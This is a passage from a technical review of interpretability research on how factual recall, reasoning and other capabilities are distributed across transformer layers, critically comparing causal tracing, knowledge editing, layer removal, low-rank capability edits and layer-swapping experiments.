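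The best layer for editing a fact may not depend much on which fact it is. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that most facts share the same best layer despite their varied content. If that holds generally, editing depth is close to the baseline in which everything peaks at the same layer, and it can't distinguish related facts from unrelated ones.

*On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) found more variation when it applied ROME to 82 facts in English in Llama 3.1 8B and measured how far each edit missed the change needed in other languages. For Hindi, the best of seven candidate layers ranged from layer 4 to layer 24, depending on the fact. One layer was best for 27 facts, compared with about 12 per layer under an even spread. So some layers are better than others on this measure too, but none was best for most facts. The two papers measure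 different things, and neither result shows that facts with similar content share a best layer.

### Three steps at different depths

Tracing and editing might also point to different layers because recalling a fact takes more than one step. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps, based on following information through GPT-2 XL and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

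First, early MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token. Geva and colleagues read the residual stream there with a version of the logit lens and measured what share of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs at that token cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%.

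Second, information about the relation, here ownership, moves to the last token of the prompt. The team showed this by preventing the last token from attending to certain words across nine layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the words outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking the subject reduced it by up to 60%, but the critical layers were higher up, so the relation reaches the last token before the subject does.

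Third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the right answer from the facts stored at the subject token. In 68.2% of prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention block at the last token, compared with 31.3% for MLP blocks. Just before extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th among the words readable at the subject token, so the heads do more than copy the top word.

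*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) confirmed the order of the last two steps in four newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method copies the activation at the last token from one prompt into another. If an activation from "The official language of France is" makes the model complete "The capital of France is" with "French", it has transferred the relation. If an activation from "The capital of Japan is" produces "Tokyo" in the same prompt, it has transferred the answer for a different country. In Llama 3 8B, relations began to transfer reliably at layer 10 of 32 and countries at layer 20. The gap was 10 to 16 layers across the four models.

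In a control, Agarwal copied the activation from the prompt about Japan's official language into the prompt about France's capital. At the middle layers where relations transferred best, the models mostly answered "French", so the activation carried the request for a language but not the answer "Japanese". Information about the country was available much earlier, at the country's own token, where copying an activation in early layers changed the answer 90% to 100% of the time.

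However, the depth of the relation step depends heavily on the success rate required to count transfer as reliable. Agarwal's main definition requires a rate above 40%. In Llama 3 8B, the relation step begins at layer 4 if the threshold is 20% and at layer 14 if it is 50%, while the answer step moves only from layer 18 to layer 20. The steps occur in the same order at every threshold tested, so their order is a much safer finding than the depth of either.

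### The depth of factual recall

The studies of GPT-2 XL by Meng and Geva and their colleagues give factual recall several different depths in the same model:

| Measurement at work | Layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring the residual stream at the last subject token: peak | 15 | 0.32 |
| Restoring MLP outputs at the last subject token: best window | 13–22 | 0.28–0.47 |
| Carrying ROME edits over to paraphrases: peak | 18 | 0.38 |
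| Restoring attention outputs at the last token of the prompt: best window | 28–37 | 0.60–0.79 |
| Attention heads whose weights link subjects to answers: most of them | 24–45 | 0.51–0.96 |

The MLP window centres on layer 17 and the attention window on layer 32. Their midpoint, 24.5, lies in neither window, so a single average would be misleading, as it would for the double-peaked probe profiles.

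"The depth of factual recall" is meaningful only for a particular step of recall, and even then the steps aren't perfectly separate. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) argues that several mechanisms contribute additively to the same answer, and finds that some information about the subject reaches the relation words before the last token uses it.

Which words a tracing experiment corrupts also determines which step it finds. Meng and colleagues added noise only to the subject and left the relation intact. Their early peak therefore shows where the model processes subjects, and could be similar for very different relations. When *Assessing Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Relation Perspective* (2023) added noise to the relation words instead, the important activations included early layers at those words and middle-layer attention at the last relation word. *Relation Also Knows* (2024)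 likewise found that the last relation word mattered most when noise hid the relation.

Facts can be related through a shared subject or a shared relation. The capital of France and the official language of France both require the model to process "France", while the capital of France and the capital of Japan require the same relation. If two facts about France have their tracing peak at the same layer under Meng and colleagues' method, the shared subject is enough to explain the match.

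### Do similar facts peak together?

If depth is a good proxy for function, questions about capitals and official languages should peak closer to each other than to questions about plurals or chemical symbols. None of these studies tests that directly. Agarwal included all four kinds of question but averaged over them, so the published depths don't show whether capitals and official languages peak close together. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) compares relations and finds that they differ in how much their signal concentrates in individual attention heads, but this finding doesn't show how deep those heads are.

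The nearest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues, who found that components for relations mostly lay in later layers, whether or not the relations had much in common. The strength of the components' effects also varied with depth in a way that doesn't fit their functions well. Components for country facts, forming the past tense and finding a word's first letter had more effect on the output in later layers, while those for translation languages and capitalisation had more effect in earlier layers. Finding a first letter was therefore closer to recalling a country fact than to capitalising a word, even though finding a first letter and capitalising both concern spelling.

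Hase and colleagues' tracing results could be used to test more directly whether facts that share a relation peak at nearby layers more often than other pairs do. CounterFact contains about 34 relations, so if the 652 facts were spread evenly, about 3% of all pairs would share one. But facts with the same relation also tend to have similar subjects. Questions about athletes involve people's names, which often take several tokens, while many countries have short, common names. If facts about countries peaked together, the cause could be the names rather than the relations.

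Using the same countries throughout would remove that problem. A researcher could ask a model for each country's capital, official language and first letter, and apply Agarwal's method to each type of question separately. The capital and language questions require knowledge about the country, while the first-letter question requires only its spelling. If the first two had similar depths and the third had a different one, even after matching for difficulty, depth would carry some information about the type of fact. Comparing the circuits for capital and country questions is more direct, because it counts the components they share.

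## Which tasks suffer when layers are removed

Tracing and editing deal with one fact at a time. Layer removal is cruder, but researchers can apply it to any task that has a score. They delete one layer, run a benchmark and measure how far accuracy falls. Repeating this for every layer produces a depth profile for the task. If depth is a good proxy for function, related tasks should lose accuracy at similar layers. The published profiles differ between tasks, but they also change with how researchers score the answers.

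### Passing the input straight through

To remove layer $\ell$, researchers skip what it would add to the residual stream, so the next layer receives the stream unchanged:

$$x_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + \text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell \quad \text{becomes} \quad x_\ell = x_{\ell-1}.$$

If $A_t$ is the full model's accuracy on task $t$, and $A_t^{(-\ell)}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, the damage is

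$$D_t(\ell) = A_t - A_t^{(-\ell)}.$$

Some tasks have more accuracy to lose than others. Suppose guessing scores 50% on two tasks, and the full model scores 95% on one and 60% on the other. If removing a layer reduces the model to guessing, accuracy falls by 45 points on the first task and only 10 on the second. Dividing each drop by the full model's margin over guessing would correct for this.

In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021) removed every possible run of consecutive layers from RoBERTa, a 12-layer encoder similar to BERT. Removing a single layer often made little difference. The main exception was the first layer, which mattered a great deal for three tasks that have little in common: judging whether sentences are grammatical, rating how similar two sentences are, and answering commonsense questions about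 short texts.

Phang and colleagues found that removing three or more consecutive middle layers greatly reduced performance on MNLI and RTE. Both tasks require the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, so in this case two closely related tasks responded similarly to layer removal. Performance on sentiment classification held up slightly better until three or four layers were removed. However, they had trained a separate copy of RoBERTa on each task, so these results come from different models with a common origin.

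The top layers mattered least. A copy trained on restaurant and business reviews scored 96.1% with all its layers and 95.5% without the top four. But ELECTRA, an encoder pretrained to spot replaced words instead of predicting masked ones, got worse after losing even one or two top layers. The importance of the top layers therefore seems to depend partly on the pretraining task.

### Shallow knowledge and deep reasoning

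The broadest comparison of tasks in current language models comes from Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*. They removed layers one at a time, mainly from Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3-8B (36 layers). They conclude that knowledge and retrieval depend mostly on shallow layers, while reasoning depends on deeper ones. The table gives their main results, with drops in percentage points.

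| Task | Model | Scoring | Largest drop | Where removal hurts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose how an everyday scene continues | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 30 | Early layers |
| KV retrieval: find the value that goes with a key | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 80 | First few layers |
| KV retrieval | LLaMA 1 7B | Likelihood | 60 | First two layers, with smaller drops at 8 and 10 |
| MathQA: multiple-choice maths problems | Llama 3.1 8B | Likelihood | 6 | Early layers, continuing into the middle |
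| GSM8K: school maths problems, with one or four worked examples | Qwen3-8B | Generated answer | Over 50 | Several layers, including 6, 23 and 35 |
| GSM8K, with step-by-step working | Llama 3.1 8B | Generated answer | 60 or more | Shallow and middle layers |

HellaSwag and KV retrieval have almost the same profile in Llama 3.1 8B, although finishing a story and looking up a key are very different tasks. This is probably because removing one of the first few layers disrupts all the later ones. The result is another version of the baseline in which all tasks peak together, but with the peak at the bottom of the model instead of the middle.

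Results on the two maths tasks, MathQA and GSM8K, offer some support for the proxy. Llama 3.1 8B loses accuracy on both when early or middle layers are removed. The drop is 6 points on MathQA and 60 on GSM8K, but this difference may partly reflect how much accuracy the full model could lose on each. MathQA has five answer options, so a model can get a fifth of the questions right by guessing, whereas guessing is useless on GSM8K.

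In Qwen3-8B, the layers whose removal hurts GSM8K performance are spread through the model. Layer 6 is in the first fifth, layer 23 is about two-thirds of the way up, and layer 35 is the last. Song and colleagues describe them as middle-to-deep layers, which fits layers 23 and 35 but not layer 6.

The researchers then removed single attention heads from layer 35. Removing certain heads lowered the score by about 60 points each, roughly as much as removing the whole layer, while removing most of the others had little effect. The paper calls the heads with large effects reasoning heads. But layer 35 is the last layer, and its output goes straight to the output step, so these heads can affect a solution only by changing which token the model writes next. They might be doing part of the reasoning, or they might help with something that any long answer needs, such as keeping to a format or stopping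 at the right point. Removing the same heads while the model copies out a long passage would help to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence for single heads is much weaker in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The most harmful single-head removals lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 3 points at layer 12, 1.5 points at layer 18 and 0.8 points at layer 30. Even on the full test set of 1,319 questions, 0.8 points is only about 11 questions, and that is the largest drop among many heads.

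### The same questions, scored in different ways

All the knowledge and retrieval results in the table use likelihood scoring, while the GSM8K results use generated answers. So the contrast between shallow knowledge and deep reasoning is also a contrast between scoring methods. Song and colleagues scored MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, in three ways, so their results can help separate the effect of scoring from the effect of task type.

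One scoring method compares the probabilities the model gives to the answer options, and a second compares the probabilities it gives to the answers as continuations of the prompt. In the third, the model generates text until it reaches a final answer. With either likelihood method, only removing the earliest layers did much damage. With generated answers, removing middle and deeper layers also caused substantial drops in performance. This happened in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. The questions and the weights were the same, so the scoring method must have changed which layers appeared to matter.

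The paper takes the extra drops as evidence that deeper layers support multi-step reasoning and long-range coherence. But there is a simpler explanation, which is that a generated answer has more opportunities to go wrong. Suppose that removing a layer introduces a fatal error at each token with probability $e$, independently of the other tokens. An answer of $n$ tokens then survives with probability

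$$P(\text{survive}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If the per-token error rate $e$ is 0.5%, a one-token answer avoids error 99.5% of the time, but a 100-token answer does so only 61% of the time. Removing the layer would look harmless on short answers and very damaging on long ones, even if the layer did the same thing in both cases.

Likelihood scoring also hides damage that a generated answer would reveal. Suppose the options "Paris" and "Lyon" score 8 and 6, and removing a layer lowers the scores to 5 and 4. "Paris" still scores higher than "Lyon", so the answer is marked correct. But if an irrelevant word now scores 5.5, the model will write that word when it has to generate the answer.

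A fairer comparison of knowledge and reasoning would use the same scoring and answers of similar length for both. Researchers could give the model the correct working for a GSM8K problem and score only the final number by likelihood, or have it write out factual answers in full. If reasoning still depended on deeper layers than knowledge did, scoring would be a much less likely explanation for the difference.

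How much a question depends on the deeper layers can also vary with what else is in the prompt. Song and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on science questions with and without supporting evidence. With the evidence, accuracy was higher and fell less after almost any layer was removed, and the benefit was largest in the middle and deeper layers. One possible reason is that the model has to recall less when the prompt supplies the facts. Another is that the evidence widens the right answer's lead over the alternatives, so removing a layer is less likely to change the model's choice.

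### What distillation changes

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It made only a modest difference in the layer-removal experiments by Song and colleagues, although they write in their abstract that it can reshape reasoning across depth. The distilled Llama was more accurate on GSM8K than the original and slightly more robust to the loss of deeper layers. In both models, removing shallow and middle layers caused the largest drops, of 60 points or more.

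The team also moved weights between the two models. Each attention block ends with a matrix that combines the outputs of its heads. Replacing this matrix in one layer of the distilled model with the original model's lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in early and middle layers, and hardly at all in later ones. When they replaced the matrices cumulatively, accuracy dropped by up to 40 points after the first few replacements, then gradually approached the original model's level as they replaced more.

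That initial drop is probably not a good measure of how much reasoning the first layers contain. A model with a few original matrices and many distilled ones is mismatched, and at that stage it performed worse than the original model. Performance recovered as more original matrices were added, which suggests that the mismatch caused part of the drop. The single-layer replacements are less affected by this problem, and they suggest that reasoning depends on early and middle layers, not deep ones.

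### Middle layers or late layers

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) place reasoning in the middle layers in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, while Li, Li and Zhou (2026) place it in the last third in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*. Both studies used GSM8K, so a difference in task can't be the main explanation for the disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied Qwen3-8B-Base, the version of Qwen3-8B before instruction training. They first compared how the activity of attention heads changed while the model answered ten GSM8K questions. Some pairs of heads jointly carried information that neither carried alone, which they took as a sign that the heads were combining information. Other pairs carried the same information from one step to the next. Heads in the first kind of pair were most common in the middle layers.

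The team also tested patterns of repeated words. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow the rule ABBA but share no words. Probes trained on one vocabulary were best at identifying the rule in the other when given what the middle layers added to the residual stream. This is good evidence that abstract patterns become decodable in those layers, but it doesn't show that the model needs them to solve maths problems.

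Their layer-removal experiments bear on that question less directly than one might expect, because they didn't measure accuracy. If $\Delta_l$ is what a later layer $l$ normally adds to the stream and $\tilde{\Delta}_l$ is what it adds after the removal of an earlier layer $s$, the score is

$$D(s,l) = \frac{\lVert \Delta_l - \tilde{\Delta}_l \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_l \rVert}, \qquad l > s.$$

The largest disturbances tended to follow the removal of middle layers. But a disturbance isn't necessarily harmful. A later layer's output may change without changing the model's answer, or may change in a way that compensates for the missing layer. The measure also can't detect the effect of removing the last layer, because there is no later layer to disturb. It therefore couldn't have found the dependence on layer 35, the last layer, that Song and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B.

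Zhang and colleagues removed heads from Gemma 3 12B and measured accuracy on GSM8K. Accuracy fell most when they removed the information-combining heads first, less when they removed heads at random, and least when they removed the information-preserving heads first. The ranking evidently identifies important heads, but the experiment compared types of head rather than layers, and it left out the first and last layers.

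The claim about the middle is also fairly loose. The information-combining heads cluster in early-to-middle layers in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, alternate with the other kind in Llama 3.1 8B, and spread widely in Gemma. The paper counts all of these patterns as an interior stage, which makes the claim hard to contradict and of little use for predicting where a particular capability should lie.

Li and colleagues used a more standard test, skipping each of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images as well as text. They measured errors on text-only problems from GSM8K and from a harder set, MATH500. Skipping late layers increased errors much more than skipping early ones. However, the researchers limited each answer to 128 tokens. Worked solutions can run longer than that, so some errors may be answers that were cut off before reaching the result. A layer whose removal only made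 the model wordier would then look important for reasoning.

They also found that visual abilities depend on early and middle layers. The contrast with reasoning reflects a difference in method as well as in capability. To test vision, they replaced the activations of the image tokens at one layer with those from another image that differed in one respect, such as the number of objects, and checked whether the answer changed. Once the text tokens have copied what they need from the image tokens, replacing the image activations has no effect, so this test is bound to show less sensitivity near the top. Skipping layers, the test they used for reasoning, doesn't have this limitation.

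The paper's case for late layers also draws on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers. The team repeated this training three times, each time preventing one third of the layers from changing. The scores on text-only maths problems were as follows:

| Version of the model | Maths score |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26 |
| After normal reinforcement learning | 34 |
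| Early third frozen | 36 |
| Middle third frozen | 38 |
| Late third frozen | 34 |

On this measure, the model gained as much with its late layers frozen as with none frozen, although Li and colleagues conclude that freezing the late layers eliminates the gains. Copying layers from a trained model into its untrained counterpart also gave mixed results. Across three training recipes, copying only the late third changed the maths score by −5, +4 and +3 points, while copying only the early third changed it by −5, +19 and +4. These experiments add little support for placing reasoning in the late layers, though they test which layers have to change for a model to improve rather than which layers it uses to reason.

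The differences between the studies are easier to see side by side:

| Study | Model | What the researchers measured | Where reasoning appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Accuracy of generated answers | Layers 6, 23 and 35, among others |
| Song and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy of generated answers | Middle and deep, or shallow and middle |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B-Base | Change in what later layers add | Middle |
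| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Errors in answers of up to 128 tokens | Last third |

Differences in method explain much of the disagreement. The two Qwen3-8B studies used nearly the same model and the same benchmark, but one measured correct answers and the other measured disturbance, which can't be measured for the last layer. Li and colleagues' late placement is harder to explain because they, like Song and colleagues, measured the accuracy of generated answers. Their models, prompts and length limits differ, and no experiment varies these one at a time.

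Differences between models probably matter too, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Song and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B as sensitive to removing middle and deep layers when the prompt includes eight worked GSM8K problems, and to removing shallow and middle layers when the prompt asks for step-by-step working. Since the description changed with the prompt for the same model and benchmark, a difference between two models in two papers could easily come from the prompts, or from how each team described an uneven curve.

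### Removing a capability with a small edit

Deleting a whole layer removes everything it does. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, tried to remove one capability while leaving the rest of the model intact. Their method keeps every layer but trains a small change to its weight matrices. For a matrix $W$, the change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $r$, the *rank*, is 2. Each change can therefore respond to only two directions in its input and write to only two directions in its output. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this leaves 8,192 numbers to train instead of about 4.2 million.

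Training reduces the gap between the model's log-probabilities for a correct and an incorrect answer, such as "bonjour" and "adios" as French for "hello". Other terms in the training objective penalise large edits and edits that respond to ordinary text. The team measures the size of the edit $BA$ to each matrix (the square root of the sum of the edit's squared entries), combines the results within each layer, and treats the layer with the largest edit as the capability's peak.

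The edits can be much more selective than adding noise to important components. One task is to identify who received an object, as in "Alice gave a book to Bob". An edit reduced accuracy on this task by 43 percentage points but raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) only from 11.1 to 11.2. Adding noise to components chosen by causal tracing reduced accuracy by 38 points but raised perplexity to 104.

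Fu and colleagues applied the method to 24 broad capabilities and to 67 grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable. Basic language tasks peaked in early-to-middle layers, complex reasoning in middle-to-late layers, and creative tasks latest. Among the grammatical phenomena, morphology (the forms of words, as in "hasn't" and "haven't") peaked earliest, while semantic phenomena had peaks throughout the model.

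The position of syntax is less clear, because the results section places it in later layers and the conclusion places it in middle layers. Probing studies had also disagreed about its position.

The team analysed peaks only in Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and reported no significance test. With so few layers, many tasks will have similar peaks by chance. If each task's peak were equally likely to fall in any layer, the probability that two tasks would peak in the same layer or in adjacent ones would be

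$$\frac{16 + 2 \times 15}{16^2} \approx 18\%.$$

The figure would be higher if some layers received larger edits regardless of the task. To support the proxy, the rate for pairs of related tasks would have to exceed the rate for all pairs, which the paper doesn't calculate. The team tested the method on five other models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but only to see whether it could remove common-sense reasoning. They didn't check whether the peaks were in the same places.

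Some peaks also come from edits that had little effect. Creative thinking fell only from 30.0% to 27.5%, and spatial reasoning rose from 72.5% to 75.0%. The test sets contained roughly 20 to 40 questions per capability, so each of these changes could be a single question. The layer where such an edit peaks is therefore weak evidence about where the capability lies.

Other edits went too far. They were meant to make the correct and incorrect answers equally likely, which should give an accuracy of about 50% when researchers check which one the model rates as more likely. Yet accuracy fell from 100% to 0% on arithmetic and from 82.5% to 0% on dialogue. An accuracy of 0% means the model consistently rates the wrong answer as more likely, so the edit may have trained in a preference for wrong answers instead of removing an ability. The edit for language generation raised perplexity from 11.1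 to 50.6, so it damaged much more than its target.

Even when an edit succeeds in spoiling the model's answer, the largest changes may not be in the layers that normally compute it. Training favors the changes that spoil the answer with the smallest penalty, and those may be in other layers. Hase and colleagues similarly found that tracing where a fact is stored doesn't reliably show which layer is best to edit.

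The most useful result for the proxy comes from another analysis of the same edits, in which Fu and colleagues joined all the trained parameters for each task into one list and calculated the correlation between every two lists. When they plotted the tasks so that similar lists were close together, grammatical phenomena of the same category clustered, and language tasks clustered separately from reasoning tasks. The semantic phenomena, whose peaks are spread over all the layers, therefore look related when we compare their whole edits but not when we compare their depths. We would expect this if related tasks rely on similar components that aren't concentrated at one depth.

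There are two problems with the clustering, though. BLiMP generates its sentences from templates, so phenomena in the same category may have similar edits partly because their sentences are similar. The correlation also compares $A$ and $B$ separately, although the model's behaviour depends only on their product. For any invertible $2 \times 2$ matrix $R$,

$$(BR^{-1})(RA) = BA,$$

so two edits can have identical effects but very different lists of numbers. This is more likely to hide similarities than to create them. Comparing the products $BA$ would avoid it, and a comparison that kept the sentence templates constant would deal with the other problem.

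### When other layers compensate

The performance lost when a layer is removed can differ from what the layer normally contributes, because other layers can compensate. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model during factual recall, a later attention layer often contributed more to the right answer than usual. They called this *self-repair* the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP blocks normally lower the score of the model's leading answer. Those blocks can lower it less when an earlier layer has contributed less, which offsets part of the loss.

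Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, teaches some models this kind of backup, but McGrath and colleagues also observed self-repair in models trained without it. In 2024, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda extended the finding to individual attention heads in several model families, using ordinary text instead of factual prompts. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts, and sometimes later components overcompensated.

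In a simple case, let $d$ be the amount that a layer directly adds to the score of the right answer, and $r$ the extra amount that later layers add when it is missing. The observed loss is

$$\text{loss} = d - r.$$

If layer 18 normally adds 3 to the score of "Paris", and layer 23 adds an extra 2 when layer 18 is removed, the score falls by only 1, and layer 18 looks a third as important as it normally is. If questions about official languages rely equally on layer 18 but have no backup at layer 23, their score falls by 3. The two tasks would have different removal profiles even though layer 18 contributes equally to both.

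Small drops in accuracy are therefore harder to interpret than large ones. A large drop shows that the model needed the layer under those conditions, though part of the drop may come from giving later layers inputs unlike those in training. A small drop could mean that the layer did nothing for the task or that another layer compensated for its removal, so the flat stretches in the likelihood profiles of Song and colleagues are weak evidence that middle and deep layers are idle during retrieval. As in the amnesic probing of BERT, repair could also distort the comparison of early and late layers, because an early layer is followed by many that might compensate, while the last layer is followed by none.

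Removing layers in pairs can reveal some of this backup. If $D(a)$ and $D(b)$ are the drops from removing each layer alone, and $D(a,b)$ is the drop from removing both, the extra damage is

$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b).$$

Suppose layers 17 and 18 can each look up a country's capital. Removing either one lowers the score by 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 40, which is 36 more than the two separate losses combined. A profile built from single removals would miss the lookup almost entirely. The RoBERTa results are similar, in that removing one middle layer often did little harm but removing several in a row badly hurt both inference tasks. However, removing more layers in a row also moves the residual stream further from the inputs the next layer was trained on, so extra damage can arise even when no layer can do another's job. Repeating the removals with pairs of layers that are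 far apart, and comparing the extra damage across tasks, would help to distinguish these two causes.

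## Swapping layers and measuring what each one adds

If a model works almost as well with layers 17 and 18 swapped, it can't matter much whether a capability peaks at layer 17 or layer 18, even though every depth profile treats them as distinct places. Researchers have tested this by rearranging the layers of trained models and measuring what each layer adds to the residual stream. They found that the first and last few layers are unlike the rest, and that models can still do many tasks after a surprising amount of rearrangement in between.

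### Swapping neighbours

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones at every depth. They tested 16 models from five families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, without retraining them. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. That range must exclude the first layer, because deleting or moving it was catastrophic in every model. Swapping the last two layers was about as bad in some models, though not in GPT-2. In an earlier deletion test, Belrose and colleagues found that only the first layer was crucial.

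In the middle of the models, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Suppose layers $a$ and $b$ add $f_a(x)$ and $f_b(x)$ to a stream $x$. The results of running $a$ first and running $b$ first differ by

$$\big[f_b(x + f_a(x)) - f_b(x)\big] - \big[f_a(x + f_b(x)) - f_a(x)\big].$$

The first bracket is how much $a$'s output changes $b$'s, and the second is how much $b$'s output would change $a$'s. If both are small, the swap is harmless. A harmless swap suggests that two neighbours don't use each other's output, but they could still do different jobs. If layer 17 looks up capital cities and layer 18 works out verb endings, their order may not matter.

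Lad and colleagues compared layers' outputs before and after a swap in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B. Most components' outputs changed little in their new position. In part of the first half of the model, though, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was closer to the usual output of the MLP it replaced than to its own. MLPs in the second half mostly kept their own output, which had almost nothing in common with their neighbours'. Neighbouring MLPs therefore seem to share some of their work in the first half, while those in the second half do separate work that doesn't depend much on their order.

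### Four proposed stages

Because the damage varied with depth, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins tokens into words and names | Early attention heads focus on the nearest tokens |
| Feature engineering | Builds features that depend on context | Probes improve, but the logit lens shows little progress towards the next word |
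| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidate next words | Neurons that promote particular words appear around the midpoint and peak at about 85% of the depth |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that no longer help | Neurons that suppress particular words become more common than those that promote them |

The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, gives the same accuracy range but renames the last stage "residual calibration" and describes the scheme as a hypothesis.

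The evidence is stronger for some stages than for others. For feature engineering, the team trained probes to judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, as with "bank" in "river bank" and "robbed bank". Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, but in the plot it ranged only from about 52% to 64% on a yes-or-no question. For the last two stages, the team also intervened on the model by repeating a block of five layers. Its predictions became more confident when the block came from the second half, which fits the idea that later layers narrow down the choice of word.

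Even if the scheme is right, we can infer little from it about which capabilities are related, because the stages describe steps that almost every task needs. Naming a capital and forming a past tense both require a model to assemble words from tokens, build features and choose the next word, so both tasks pass through all four stages. Two computations in the same stage would share a type of operation but not necessarily a subject. Lad and colleagues also caution that the boundaries are approximate, a single layer may take part in several stages, and individual tokens may follow different paths.

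### Shuffling the middle of the model

Swapping neighbours moves each layer by only one place. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the whole middle of a model at once, mainly in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large. They left some layers at each end alone, varied how many layers in between they changed, and compared the average or median score over several benchmarks. From the most harmful change to the least, they

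1. replaced all the middle layers with copies of the centre layer
2. skipped the middle layers
3. ran them in parallel on the same input and averaged the results
4. ran them in reverse order
5. ran them in random order
6. ran them in parallel and fed the average back in, three times in all.

Copying the centre layer quickly reduced performance to the level of guessing, while the other changes caused a more gradual decline. The BERT models had some further training after each change, so they could adapt, but the Llama models had none.

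Reversing the layers did less harm than leaving them out, so layers evidently still contribute when they run in the wrong order. Order also matters, since shuffling the layers randomly did less harm than reversing them. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a random shuffle keeps any two layers in their original order half the time, while a reversal never does.

The parallel results are harder to interpret because averaging also shrinks what each layer adds. If $M$ layers receive the stream $x$ and layer $i$ adds $f_i(x)$ to it, the average of their outputs is

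$$x + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x).$$

When the outputs of ten parallel layers are averaged, each layer contributes a tenth of what it would add on its own. Some of the damage may come from this shrinkage rather than the loss of order. Feeding the average back in adds another small contribution each time, so it would help even if no layer needed another's output. Sun and colleagues found that the best number of passes grew roughly in proportion to the number of parallel layers, as we'd expect if the extra passes mainly make up for the shrinkage. They suggest instead that some layers contribute only once they receive the right input. Adding up the contributions instead of averaging them would help separate the two explanations.

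Sun and colleagues conclude from the copying experiment that the middle layers perform different functions. If the layers all had the same effect, replacing them with copies of one would change nothing, so the experiment does rule out identical layers. But it doesn't measure how different they are, because copying did more harm than skipping. Some of the harm must have come from the copies themselves as well as from the loss of the other layers' work, perhaps because the copies made the same change to the stream repeatedly.

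Some tasks depended on order much more than others. Under most of the changes, scores fell fastest on GSM8K and on ARC, a set of science exam questions. They fell more slowly on HellaSwag and on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Running layers in parallel lowered scores gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K, where they fell more steeply. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning needs steps in a particular order. The length of the answers may explain part of the drop on GSM8K, but not the result for ARC, where the model only chooses an option.

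The team also measured the cosine similarity between the residual streams after different layers, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The 40 layers of Llama 2 13B fell into four groups by similarity: layer 0, layers 1 to 3, the middle 34 or 35 layers, and the last one or two. If two capabilities peaked at random layers, both would fall in the large middle group about three-quarters of the time. Knowing only that two tasks depend on the middle of this model therefore gives almost no information about whether they are related.

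### What each layer adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found a division within that large middle region. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model, on ten GSM8K problems. Their first measure is the size of what a layer adds, relative to the stream it receives:

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \text{attn}_\ell + \text{mlp}_\ell \rVert}{\lVert x_{\ell-1} \rVert}.$$

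This was fairly steady in the first half of the model and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

Some decline is unavoidable, because the stream grows as layers add to it. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to all the previous ones, the stream would grow in proportion to $\sqrt{\ell}$, and each layer's relative contribution would be about $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. It would fall from 0.22 after 20 layers to 0.16 after 40 and 0.11 after 80, which is too gradual to explain a sudden drop at the midpoint.

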